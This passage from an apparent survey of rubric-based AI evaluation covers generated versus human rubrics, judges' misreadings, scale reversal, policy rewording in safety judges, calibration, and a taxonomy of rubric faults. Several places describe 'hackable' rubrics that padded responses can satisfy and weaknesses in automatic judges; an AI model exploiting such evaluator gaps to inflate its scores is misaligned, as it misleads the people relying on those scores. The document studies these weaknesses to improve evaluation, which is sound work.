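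A score of 30 percent on a two-way choice means that the judge usually prefers the wrong response. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 already favoured compliance on the safety pairs without any rubric. They were right on about 33 percent of them, nearly the same as with most of the rubrics they wrote. There are only about 80 safety pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of 50 points or more is far too large to be chance. A safety policy in the rubric writer's instructions might close much of the gap, since the request itself contains no rule for when to refuse.

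### Counting shared criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria directly. Suppose people wrote M criteria and a model wrote K. H of the human criteria match at least one generated criterion, and U of the generated criteria match no human one. Then

rubric recall = H / M

hallucination rate = U / K

precision = 1 − U / K

structural F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

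For the medicine leaflet, suppose people wrote five criteria: the word limit, the drug's name, the main side effects, the alcohol warning and plain language. A model writes ten, of which one covers the drug's name, one covers plain language and two cover the word limit. The model's criteria therefore cover 3 of the 5 human criteria, so recall is 0.6. Four of the model's ten criteria match a human criterion, so precision is 0.4 and the hallucination rate is 0.6. F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.48.

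This example shows two problems with the measure. Deleting the duplicate word limit would improve the rubric but lower precision to 3/9 and F1 to 0.43. Also, one of the six unmatched criteria might be "says what to do after a missed dose", which is sensible to check but counts as a hallucination because the annotators didn't list it.

A model decided which criteria matched, under a strict rule that both had to accept and reject essentially the same responses. These are the results for five of the rubric-writing methods:

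| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Hallucination rate | Structural F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% | 24.8 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 28.3 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 31.5 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 38.2 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 38.3 |

CheckEval has the highest recall, probably because people choose its headings, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Its rubrics still missed nearly half of the human criteria.

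The hallucination rates overstate how often the model invented criteria. In a separate analysis, a model rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9 percent of generated criteria and 10.1 percent of human ones. If those ratings are roughly right, most of the unmatched criteria were relevant checks that the annotators had left out or had written more broadly or narrowly. The matching was also imperfect, since people agreed with the model's decisions on only 79 percent of 200 sampled criteria.

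F1 doesn't predict how well a rubric works either. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, accuracy was 57.8 percent with OpenRubrics and 53.8 percent with CheckEval, although CheckEval had the higher F1. F1 treats all criteria alike, even though one missing criterion can decide the outcome of a comparison and several unneeded ones can have no effect.

Two 2026 papers handle unmatched criteria more carefully. *From Structure to Validity* reports "valid novelty" separately from coverage, so that a useful new criterion doesn't count as an error. *DoGBench*, which tests whether AI agents can write software documentation, examined the 137 generated criteria absent from the software maintainers' rubrics and classed 76 of them as routine or defensive checks that reviewers often leave unstated. When experts later read the generated rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they had not thought of themselves,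 though people may accept a plausible criterion more readily than they would propose it.

### Errors that remain with human rubrics

No judge in RubricBench got much above 85 percent accuracy, even with rubrics written by people. Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric to see how much of the remaining error comes from the judge.

| Who judged | Human rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
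|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People did almost as badly as Gemini with the generated rubrics, which suggests that the rubrics were the main problem. With human-written rubrics, people still disagreed with the label on 8 percent of pairs, perhaps because the label was debatable or the rubric was incomplete. Gemini disagreed on another 9 percent, where the more likely cause is how it applied the rubric. With 100 pairs, either percentage could be off by several points.

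Zhang and colleagues describe four ways judges went wrong with a human rubric. In one, the judge treats a firm requirement as something that other strengths can outweigh, as in the replacement-code example from the first section. In another, the judge changes the priorities. For example, one request about a quarterback required a real player from the NFL, the American professional football league, and screenplay format. Response A was a screenplay about a fictional player. Response B named a real player but set the story in college football and wasn't a screenplay. The judge noted that both responses failed the NFL requirement, then counted criteria and chose A because it met four out of five.

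Judges also struggled when neither response deserved to pass. On the SQL request, one judge chose a response mainly because its code compiled, although the part meant to do the conversion contained only comments.

In the remaining case, about drinking water, both responses met every criterion, so the judge invented another consideration to break the tie. Zhang and colleagues count this as an execution error. It could equally be a specification error, because the judge had to pick one response and the rubric gave no basis for the choice.

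### Hard pairs and ordinary ones

Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor rubrics are the main obstacle to reliable automatic judging. Their experiment supports this for the pairs of responses they tested, but they chose pairs on which superficial judging fails. Without a rubric, two of the judges scored about 40 percent, well below chance, which would be very strange on a random sample.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten ordinary pairs is like those in RubricBench, and that Gemini 3 Pro judges 90 percent of the others correctly with either kind of rubric. Its overall accuracy would be 87.0 percent with its own rubrics and 89.3 percent with human ones, a gap of about 2 points, compared with 22 on RubricBench.

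*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a less selective set of responses. It collected responses from eight models to each of 700 requests in health, finance, law and research that had expert-written rubrics. A single judge model scored the responses with the expert rubric and with generated ones. The rankings from GPT-5.2's rubrics had an average Spearman correlation of 0.43 with those from the expert rubrics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's reached 0.41. The other five general-purpose models ranged from 0.28 to 0.37.

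The agreement was much weaker among good responses. When the researchers kept only the three responses that the expert rubric scored highest, the correlation fell to 0.17 for GPT-5.2 and 0.16 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some drop is inevitable, because small scoring errors can reorder responses of similar quality. But the pattern fits RubricBench's finding that generated rubrics help separate good responses from bad ones and help much less when both look good. A researcher comparing two leading models will mostly have pairs in which both responses look good.

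GPT-5.2's rubrics put 58 percent of pairs in the same order as the expert rubrics. This is close to the RubricBench results but not comparable with them, because this study counts a pair as a disagreement if one rubric ties the two responses and the other doesn't. That probably explains why DeepSeek-V3.2's rubrics agreed with the experts' on only 42 percent of pairs despite a positive correlation (0.28). Longer rubrics tend to produce fewer ties, so they have an advantage on this measure.

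That may have helped the rubric writers that Chen, Li and colleagues trained themselves, whose rubrics were about twice as long as GPT-5.2's. During training, the writer produces eight rubrics for a request. A fixed model writes a response to satisfy each rubric, then scores every response with every rubric. Let sᵢⱼ be the score that the response written for rubric i receives under rubric j, and Pⱼ the highest possible score under rubric j. With m usable rubrics, the main reward for rubric i is

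(sᵢ₁/P₁ + … + sᵢₘ/Pₘ) / m

If a response scores 10 out of 10, 8 out of 10 and 3 out of 5 on three rubrics, the rubric it was written to satisfy receives a reward of (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8. A narrow rubric receives a lower reward, because a response written to satisfy it will miss criteria in the other rubrics.

The largest trained writer, with 14 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.46, slightly above GPT-5.2. This reward alone raised the 8-billion-parameter version's correlation from 0.32 to 0.44. The method needs no expert rubrics during this stage, but it rewards agreement among rubrics from one model. If all eight rubrics omit the alcohol warning, the reward will not reflect the omission.

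### General qualities and factual detail

Generated rubrics look better when the criteria are general. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five models write one rubric for a whole dataset instead of one for each request. It applied this framework, GER-Eval, to conversations, responses to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old.

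In GER-Eval, many of the models' criteria matched those the datasets' creators had defined. When the models wrote criteria without sample material, an average of 91 percent of their distinct criteria for conversations and 61 percent of those for news summaries had a human counterpart. In RubricBench, the equivalent figure was between 24 and 46 percent. General criteria such as "coherence" or "fluency" are easier to match than the specific thing a response has to get right. Each GER-Eval rubric also has only five to eight criteria, so a single one can change a percentage by up to 20 points.

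The models could also apply their own criteria somewhat consistently. Siro and colleagues compared each model's scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. The correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.8 in eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but it fell as low as 0.25 for GPT-4o mini on biomedical summaries. Different models agreed with each other less. In their survey, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against writing a rubric with one model and using it with any other. Their warning is reasonable, although newer models may interpret criteria more similarly.

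Models also had trouble with factual tasks when they applied the human criteria. Their scores correlated with people's scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on conversations and responses to instructions, about 0.5 on news summaries and below 0.3 on biomedical summaries. Those criteria were written for a whole dataset, and the judge had to supply the medical facts itself. RubricBench's human rubrics were written for individual requests and included more of the information the judge needed, which may be why they helped so much.

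### What the rubric writer knows

The gap can also shrink when the rubric writer is given more than the request. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested generated rubrics for judging whether an AI agent has reproduced the experiments in a research paper. People spent many tens of hours per paper writing such rubrics for *PaperBench* (2025), with two engineers drafting each rubric and one of the paper's original authors checking it.

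Hong and colleagues tried four ways of generating the rubrics with two models. In the settings they call augmented, scores from the generated rubrics agreed much better with scores from the reference rubrics, and the best setting came close to the human baseline. The overlap between the generated and reference criteria improved only modestly. As in RubricBench, overlap was a poor measure of how useful a rubric was, but here it understated the quality of the generated rubrics.

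These rubrics were still often too fine-grained, adapted poorly to the paper's field and tended to give high scores. Generous scores don't necessarily change the ranking, but they will mislead anyone who wants to know whether a particular attempt succeeded. The ranking evidence is also coarse because each paper had only about five attempts. With five scores, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers a perfect Spearman correlation to 0.9.

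*DoGBench* gave its rubric writers research on each task and expert-reviewed writing principles. Their rubrics covered 90.9 percent of the maintainers' 242 criteria, compared with 53.8 percent for the best method in RubricBench. Scores given to the same work under the two kinds of rubric had a correlation of 0.755. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) reports that a system that draws on earlier requests and their rubrics agreed with expert rubrics better than earlier automatic methods did on both RubricBench and HealthBench.

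These studies isolate the effect of context less cleanly than RubricBench isolates the effect of the rubric, because their tasks and matching rules also differ. Some comparisons give the person more information than the model. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the author wrote checks for 72 reports on weaknesses that the author knew had been planted in test environments, while the model wrote its checks from inventories of the environments. The hand-written and generated checks differed sharply in strictness. Across all the rubrics tested, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from about 4 to 96 percent depending on what the checks required, whereas changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. Because the author knew the answers, these results don't show that people write better checks than models.

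Expert rubrics are not always a sound standard for judging generated ones. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a study of rubrics for financial research, notes that the expert rubrics in one benchmark list many facts that the request doesn't ask for. A generated rubric that leaves these out will score poorly for agreement, although it may be fairer to the target. A useful baseline would be the agreement between two experts who independently write rubrics for the same request. Without it, a correlation of 0.46 is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how close to 1 a second expert would come.

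### Agreement depends on the measure

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* that measured agreement between generated and human-written rubrics depends heavily on how a match is defined. They had Claude Opus 5 and two other models write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. For the same rubrics, the F1 score was around 0.5 when a model rated how similar the criteria were, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

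One proposed test checks whether a response scores higher on the physicians' rubric after it is edited to meet the generated one. GPT-5.6 Terra answers a question, then edits its answer as little as possible so that it meets every criterion in the generated rubric. The judge scores both versions with the physicians' rubric. If the original meets 6 of the physicians' 10 criteria and the edited version meets 7, it has gained 1 of the 4 criteria it was missing, or 25 percent.

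Answers edited to satisfy Opus 5's rubrics gained 11 percent of the physicians' criteria they had been missing, and the gains with the other two models' rubrics were too small to distinguish from zero. But when GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail the generated rubrics, the answers lost 55 to 70 percent of the physicians' criteria they had met. The generated rubrics were therefore much more useful for detecting that an answer had got worse than for improving it.

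Part of this contrast comes from the editing. Answers that had to fail every generated criterion shrank to 42 percent of their original length on average, and an answer with most of its content removed will do badly on almost any rubric. But the pattern also appeared when Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to change the result on one criterion at a time, which barely shortened them. Editing an answer to meet a generated criterion it had failed did not improve its result on any physician criterion in 82 to 87 percent of cases. When the edit made an answer fail a generated criterion it had met, its results on the physician criteria got no worse in 47 to 57 percent of cases.

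A likely reason is that a strong model already meets the obvious criteria, which both physicians and models tend to list, so the criteria it fails are more often ones that only the physicians or only the models listed. This could also explain why GPT-5.2's rubrics agreed less with the experts' on the best responses. The contrast held for most of the models whose answers the researchers tested, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

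In the reverse test, which matters more for tracking progress, GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to meet all the physicians' criteria, and the judge scored them with the generated rubrics. The improvement in score was clearly above zero only with the rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest model that wrote them, and even that improvement was not clearly larger than those with the other models' rubrics. A developer who relied on such rubrics could make a health chatbot better by physicians' standards and see almost no change in its score.

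## How judges read and misread a rubric

A judge with a sound rubric can still apply it wrongly. Suppose one criterion for the medicine leaflet is "mentions drowsiness and nausea". The judge overlooks a requirement if it passes a summary that mentions only drowsiness, and adds one if it fails a summary for not saying how common the side effects are. A judge can also respond to the form of a rubric instead of its meaning, for example by changing its verdict when someone rewords the criterion or renumbers the scale. Judges in RubricBench made errors of this kind even with human-written rubrics, but the benchmark measured only their choice between two responses, not their verdict on each criterion.

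### Overlooked and added requirements

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) tests how reliably language models judge whether an output meets a single criterion. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each pairing a model's output with one human-written criterion. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report by an agent that searches for sources. In the other 843 it is the full record of a coding agent's work, including its tool calls and failed attempts. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the coding records about 49,000. Two groups of people separately labelled each criterion as met or unmet. They agreed on 90.4 percent, and the researchers rechecked the evidence to settle the rest.

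In the coding cases, 698 of the 843 criteria were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 83 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. By this measure, always answering "met" scores 50. They tested 18 judges, including these five:

| Who judged | Research reports | Coding records |
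|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Researchers' own annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges were about as accurate as people, even though the comparison favoured people by using their labels as the standard wherever the two groups agreed. But small error rates add up over a whole rubric. If a judge is right on 90 percent of criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all the criteria in a ten-item rubric right only 35 percent of the time. The criteria in this comparison were also unusually clear, because the researchers had removed any that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. A generated rubric that nobody has checked may still contain such criteria.

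In one error, a criterion required a table's row on a particular study to include the study's title, industry diversification and a statistic called the F-test. Qwen3.5-27B overlooked these requirements and passed the row, which looked complete because it gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In another error, a research report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. People marked the criterion as met, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the report for not calling the filters a necessary mitigation, which the criterion did not require.

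Judges can also replace a rule with one that seems more sensible. One coding criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is usually good behaviour, but here it did not meet the criterion.

A judge's strictness can depend on the task. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements in the coding records, but accepted partial reasoning in the research reports. A researcher who picks a judge for its strictness on one kind of output can't assume it will be strict on another.

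### Renumbering the levels

A rubric may define 5 as "excellent" and 1 as "very poor". The numbers are only labels, so a judge that follows the definitions should reach the same judgment if 1 means "excellent" and 5 means "very poor". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this in November with seven judges on each of five benchmarks.

They converted each reversed score r back to the usual scale with 6 − r. Suppose a judge rates a response "good", which is 4 on the usual scale. On the reversed scale "good" is 2, which converts back to 4 and agrees with the first score. If the judge answers 4 again instead, the converted score is 2 and the two scores disagree.

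Judges also vary when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues ran the original rubric twice. Their measure is

Δ = A_repeat − A_reversed

where A_repeat is the share of responses with identical scores in the two ordinary runs, and A_reversed is the share with identical scores after reversal and conversion. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 looked equally robust, with reversed agreement of 0.808 and 0.819. But Gemma had repeated its own scores 97.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2 percent. Reversal therefore cost Gemma 16.9 points and GPT-5.4 about 4.

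Δ was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and zero in the other. In 30 of them, it exceeded 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a practical effect. The largest value was 0.333, for Gemma on a ten-point scale, where exact agreement is harder. Bigger models were not reliably better, as Qwen3.5-122B had a larger (worse) Δ than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

This is good evidence that numbering affects scores, but Δ doesn't measure the size of the judge's errors. A shift from 4 to 3 counts the same as a complete inversion from 5 to 1. People might also make mistakes with a scale on which 1 is best, because it goes against a strong convention. Most rubrics follow the convention, so the practical risk is greatest for those that don't, such as a scale on which 10 means the most flattery.

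For six of the seven judges, reversal had less effect on ratings of a summary's consistency with its source than on ratings of its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that criteria are more robust when the judge can check them against something outside the rubric. However, safety was among the most affected, even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

They also tried averaging the ordinary score with the converted reversed score. On three benchmarks with a known better response, this improved accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations. But averaging any two runs reduces noise, so they compared this mixed average with the average of two ordinary runs and the average of two reversed runs. The mixed average didn't clearly beat both in any of the 20 combinations they tested. On one benchmark, it gained Gemma 2.8 points over two ordinary runs but only 0.2 over two reversed ones,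 so the benefit there came mostly from the reversed scale rather than from opposite errors cancelling out.

### Rewordings that should change nothing

Some judges use a written policy as the rubric for deciding whether an AI agent's actions were safe. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had a model rewrite such a policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, swapping phrases such as "must not" and "is prohibited from", and moving exceptions to the start. They kept a rewrite only if three people agreed that it preserved six aspects of the policy's meaning, including its scope and exceptions.

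They too subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed on a simple repeat. The extra changes came to 3.5 percent of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.1 for GPT-5.4 mini, the last too small to distinguish from zero. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four judges, changing an extra 9.1 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts. For Gemini, changing the sentence structure had the largest effect, altering an extra 10.4 percent of verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one leading model they tested, showed no extra changes.

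As a control, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which ought to change verdicts. It changed 32 to 71 percent of them, almost all in the expected direction, from "unsafe" to "safe". This effect was several times larger than that of the cosmetic changes. The results therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength and can't tell them apart.

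They also call GPT-5.6 Sol fragile, partly because 31 percent of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent policies. But that figure includes changes that would have happened on a simple repeat. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 6.3 percent of its verdicts even when nothing was reworded, so its problem was inconsistency rather than sensitivity to wording.

A judge can also be consistent but wrong. In one example from Weng and colleagues, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request, yet the judge calls its behaviour unsafe in every run with the original policy. Moving the exceptions to the start changes the verdict to "safe". Weng and colleagues count this change as a failure, and it is a failure of consistency, but the new verdict seems correct.

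*JudgeSense* (2026) compared reworded instructions on a broader set of 25 judges and 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four of its tasks, and by a practically meaningful amount on two. It also found a weakness in measuring sensitivity to wording as the gap between a judge's agreement on repeats and its agreement across wordings. One judge seemed less sensitive when it ran inside an agent system than when the researchers called it directly, because its agreement on repeats had fallen even more than its agreement across wordings. For example, a judge with 98 percent agreement on repeats and 90 percent across wordings has a gap of 8 points. If those figures fall to 70 and 68, the gap shrinks to 2 although the judge has become much less consistent. Researchers should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

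### Predicting the verdict without the response

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested whether the text of a criterion is enough to predict the judge's verdict. They had four models answer the health questions in HealthBench and one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, grade the answers against the physicians' criteria. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion alone, without the question or the response. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. The exact figures warrant caution because the paper's cross-validation and separate test set results match to three decimals on all 20 measures, which is very unlikely with different data. Simpler classifiers also beat chance, as did classifiers on a second benchmark about research questions.

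This result doesn't show that the judge is biased, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose responses meet half of the criteria 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, and the judge never makes a mistake. A classifier that learns to tell the two kinds apart by their wording will predict 90 percent of the verdicts correctly. Each of HealthBench's negative criteria describes a fault that most responses don't have, so "not met" is usually the right verdict. Words such as "fail" and "not" were indeed more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

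Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the prediction, and they don't claim that the wording causes the verdict. To test the judge more directly, they had Mistral-7B write pairs of responses, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs, did the opposite in 17.8 percent, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Random verdicts would put 25 percent of pairs in each of the first two groups, so the judge was only somewhat better than chance. However, Mistral-7B is a small model, and some of its responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, despite a manual check.

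Another test reversed the criterion and left the response unchanged. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8 percent of cases with one model's responses and 32.2 percent with another's. Many of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a summary that doesn't mention alcohol fails both "advises against alcohol" and "says that alcohol is safe". In nearly all the unchanged cases, the judge answered "not met" both times.

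The tests therefore suggest that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, is a poor judge of health responses, but they provide little evidence about better judges. A more direct test would have people label the same verdicts and then check whether the wording of a criterion predicts the judge's *mistakes*. That test would detect a judge that failed good responses whenever a criterion contained "must", without flagging criteria that were merely hard to meet.

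### Rubric scores and direct comparison in legal work

Even careful scoring can lose information that a direct comparison would keep. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers assess work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the work, with instructions to make each piece excellent, good or intermediate. For some tasks the lawyers scored each piece with a rubric written by legal experts, and for others they chose the better of two pieces.

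When Chen and colleagues combined the lawyers' judgments for each task, the ranking from comparisons had an average Spearman correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from rubric scores. They take this as a sign that rubric criteria can be disconnected from the quality experts recognise.

The two methods differed much less on single judgments. Lawyers chose the better piece in 66.9 percent of direct comparisons, while its rubric score was higher in 54.2 percent, counting ties as half. Pooling many judgments turns a modest advantage into a nearly perfect ranking of three levels. Direct comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

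Length probably explains part of the advantage. The better piece was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker piece in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. Preference for the excellent piece fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. If length adds l points when it favours the excellent piece and removes l when it doesn't, and all other differences add q, then

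50 + q + l = 70.3

50 + q − l = 43.7

This gives q = 7.0 and l = 13.3, so length accounts for about 66 percent of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. A longer legal analysis may be better, so this may not all be bias. But without the effect of length, lawyers would have chosen the excellent piece about 57 percent of the time, which is close to the rubric's unadjusted 54.2 percent.

These results come from people, so misreading by a language model can't explain why the rubrics did poorly. The rubrics may not have covered what separated the three levels, since about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. Eight model judges also recovered the intended order better by comparing than by scoring. For GPT-5.4, this was partly because penalties cancelled out the extra points that better work earned. Removing the penalties substantially improved its rubric ranking but made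 little difference to the lawyers' ranking.

A judge can also use a rubric to compare answers in pairs. On American law exams, this worked as well as ordinary rubric scoring, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers. The review also describes a Polish study in which a judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis but still gave three model-written rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

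### Fixed interpretation, cited evidence and calibration

RULERS, a system that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tries to control how a judge reads a rubric. It works in three steps:

1. A model turns the human rubric into a checklist with rules for evidence. The system then locks this version and uses it for every response, so the judge doesn't reinterpret the rubric each time.
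2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence from the response. A program checks the citation where it can.
3. The system uses up to 200 human-scored examples to convert the judge's marks into scores on the human scale. It first fits a formula that predicts human scores from the marks. It then matches positions in the two distributions, so that a result higher than 70 percent of the judge's results becomes the score higher than 70 percent of human scores.

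Locking the reading of a rubric makes it consistent, but if that reading is wrong, the judge applies the same mistake to every response. A citation check can confirm that a passage exists without confirming that it supports the verdict. Calibration can correct a judge that is always too generous, but not one that confuses good responses with bad ones.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. RULERS did best in 14 of 16 combinations of judge and dataset, but the competing methods in that comparison had no calibration. The fairer test gives direct scoring the same 200 examples. These are the results with GPT-4o mini:

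| Method | Essays (ASAP 2.0) | Summaries (SummHF) | Learners' essays (DREsS) | Text from data (WebNLG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| Direct scoring, calibrated | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
| RULERS without locking | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| RULERS without evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| RULERS without matched distributions | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
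| Full RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |

Calibration alone provided about a third of the improvement on the two essay datasets and just over half on the other two, and structured scoring provided the rest. On summaries, the remaining advantage of 0.03 is within the margin of error, and with only 100 examples, calibrated direct scoring did better than RULERS.

Removing any one step lowered agreement on all four datasets, but most of these drops are small compared with their uncertainty, so they don't show which step matters most. The version without matched distributions still used the formula fitted to human scores, so the table has no result for locking and evidence without human scores. Agreement stayed fairly steady when the researchers paraphrased the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. All the judges were versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer models may gain less.

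### One criterion at a time

Researchers often save money by asking a judge to check several criteria in one call. On a fifth of the RuVerBench cases, this made little difference for research reports. With four criteria per call, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.8. For coding records, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call than with one. GLM-5.1 lost 23 points with four and 35 with five.

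The size of these losses is uncertain. A fifth of the coding cases contains only about 30 unmet criteria, so a few verdicts can change balanced accuracy a lot, and Kimi K2.6 unexpectedly lost more with four criteria (31 points) than with five (20). Still, the losses are large enough to make separate calls the safer choice for long records, although the judge then has to process the same 49,000 tokens for every criterion.

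Telling the judge to be strict and pass a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely was a less dependable remedy. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, which makes sense if some judges are too lenient and others are already too strict.

Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict is right with probability p and the runs are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

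p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each vote by a judge has a 0.8 chance of being correct, a majority of three independent votes is correct with probability 0.90. If the chance is 0.4, the majority is correct with probability only 0.35, so voting makes a judge worse on criteria that it usually misreads. In RuVerBench, three to five votes gave most of the available benefit, which was at best about 4 points on coding records. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine, because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria and more votes made those errors more likely.

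## Checking and repairing rubrics before use

Taking more votes can't fix a rubric that omits the alcohol warning, because every vote applies the same incomplete list. Researchers can check for such faults before scoring anything. Reading the rubric takes the least effort. Testing it requires a few responses that the researcher already knows to be good or bad, and statistical screening requires responses from many systems and verdicts from several judges.

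### Reading for known faults

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide a list of faults to look for, called RIFT. They started from 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. Three experts criticised a first batch in their own words, GPT-5.2 proposed categories from these criticisms, and the experts revised the categories on further batches until no new faults turned up. The first version, from April 2026, has eight faults in three groups, illustrated here with the medicine leaflet:

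| Group | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | "The summary is clear", with no account of what counts as clear |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | One criterion for naming the drug, listing side effects and keeping to 100 words |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | "The dose is correct", without the correct dose |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | "Uses bullet points", which the task doesn't ask for |
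| Content validity | Missing criteria | Nothing about the alcohol warning |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | "Lists at least ten warnings", which a response can meet by padding |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Criteria so easy that good and bad summaries score nearly the same |
| Consequential validity | Redundant | Separate points for "plain language" and "easy to read" |

Reliability faults make graders disagree. A rubric with a content validity fault measures the wrong thing or leaves something out. Consequential validity faults make the final scores less useful even if each criterion is clear.

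A rubric needs to be checked as a whole as well as one criterion at a time. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks, treats missing criteria, hackability, low signal and redundancy as properties of the whole rubric. Under RIFT's instructions, the reader finds a missing criterion by listing what the task requires and then looking for a criterion that covers each requirement. This works only if the reader knows the subject well enough to think of requirements such as the alcohol warning.

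A revised version from October 2026 drops low signal, separates misaligned from rigid criteria and adds a fault in the weights. A simple test for this fault is to calculate how much of the score a response keeps if it fails only the most important requirement. A leaflet summary that omits the warning, worth 5 points, keeps 8 of 13 points, or 62 percent. It would keep 89 percent if the warning were worth 1 point. Aich and colleagues had a panel of five rate how necessary each criterion was in 60 rubrics written by experts. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare weights with ratings, less necessary criteria tended to get more points. Five raters give only a coarse measure, so a few of the 10 may be due to chance, but the average correlation between weights and ratings was also low, at 0.195.

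Software can find some faults in rubrics. In the first version, automatic checks matched the experts' labels best for subjective wording, with an F1 of 0.86, while a model looking for hackable rubrics scored 0. This makes sense, because vague words are visible in the text, but recognizing a hackable rubric requires imagining a response that exploits it. For the October version, the researchers damaged good rubrics in 720 ways and computed 17 measurements of each result. A simple classifier identified the type of damage 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for a leading model asked directly and 12.5 percent for guessing. However, each of these rubrics had only one type of fault, and the researchers acknowledge that real faults are subtler and overlap.

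When the researchers merged several criteria into one, which is a fault in a rubric, the average relevance of the criteria went up because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. A rubric writer that tried to maximise this measurement would therefore tend to bundle criteria.

Even human-written rubrics need this kind of reading. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* removed about 6 percent of its source criteria after such a reading.

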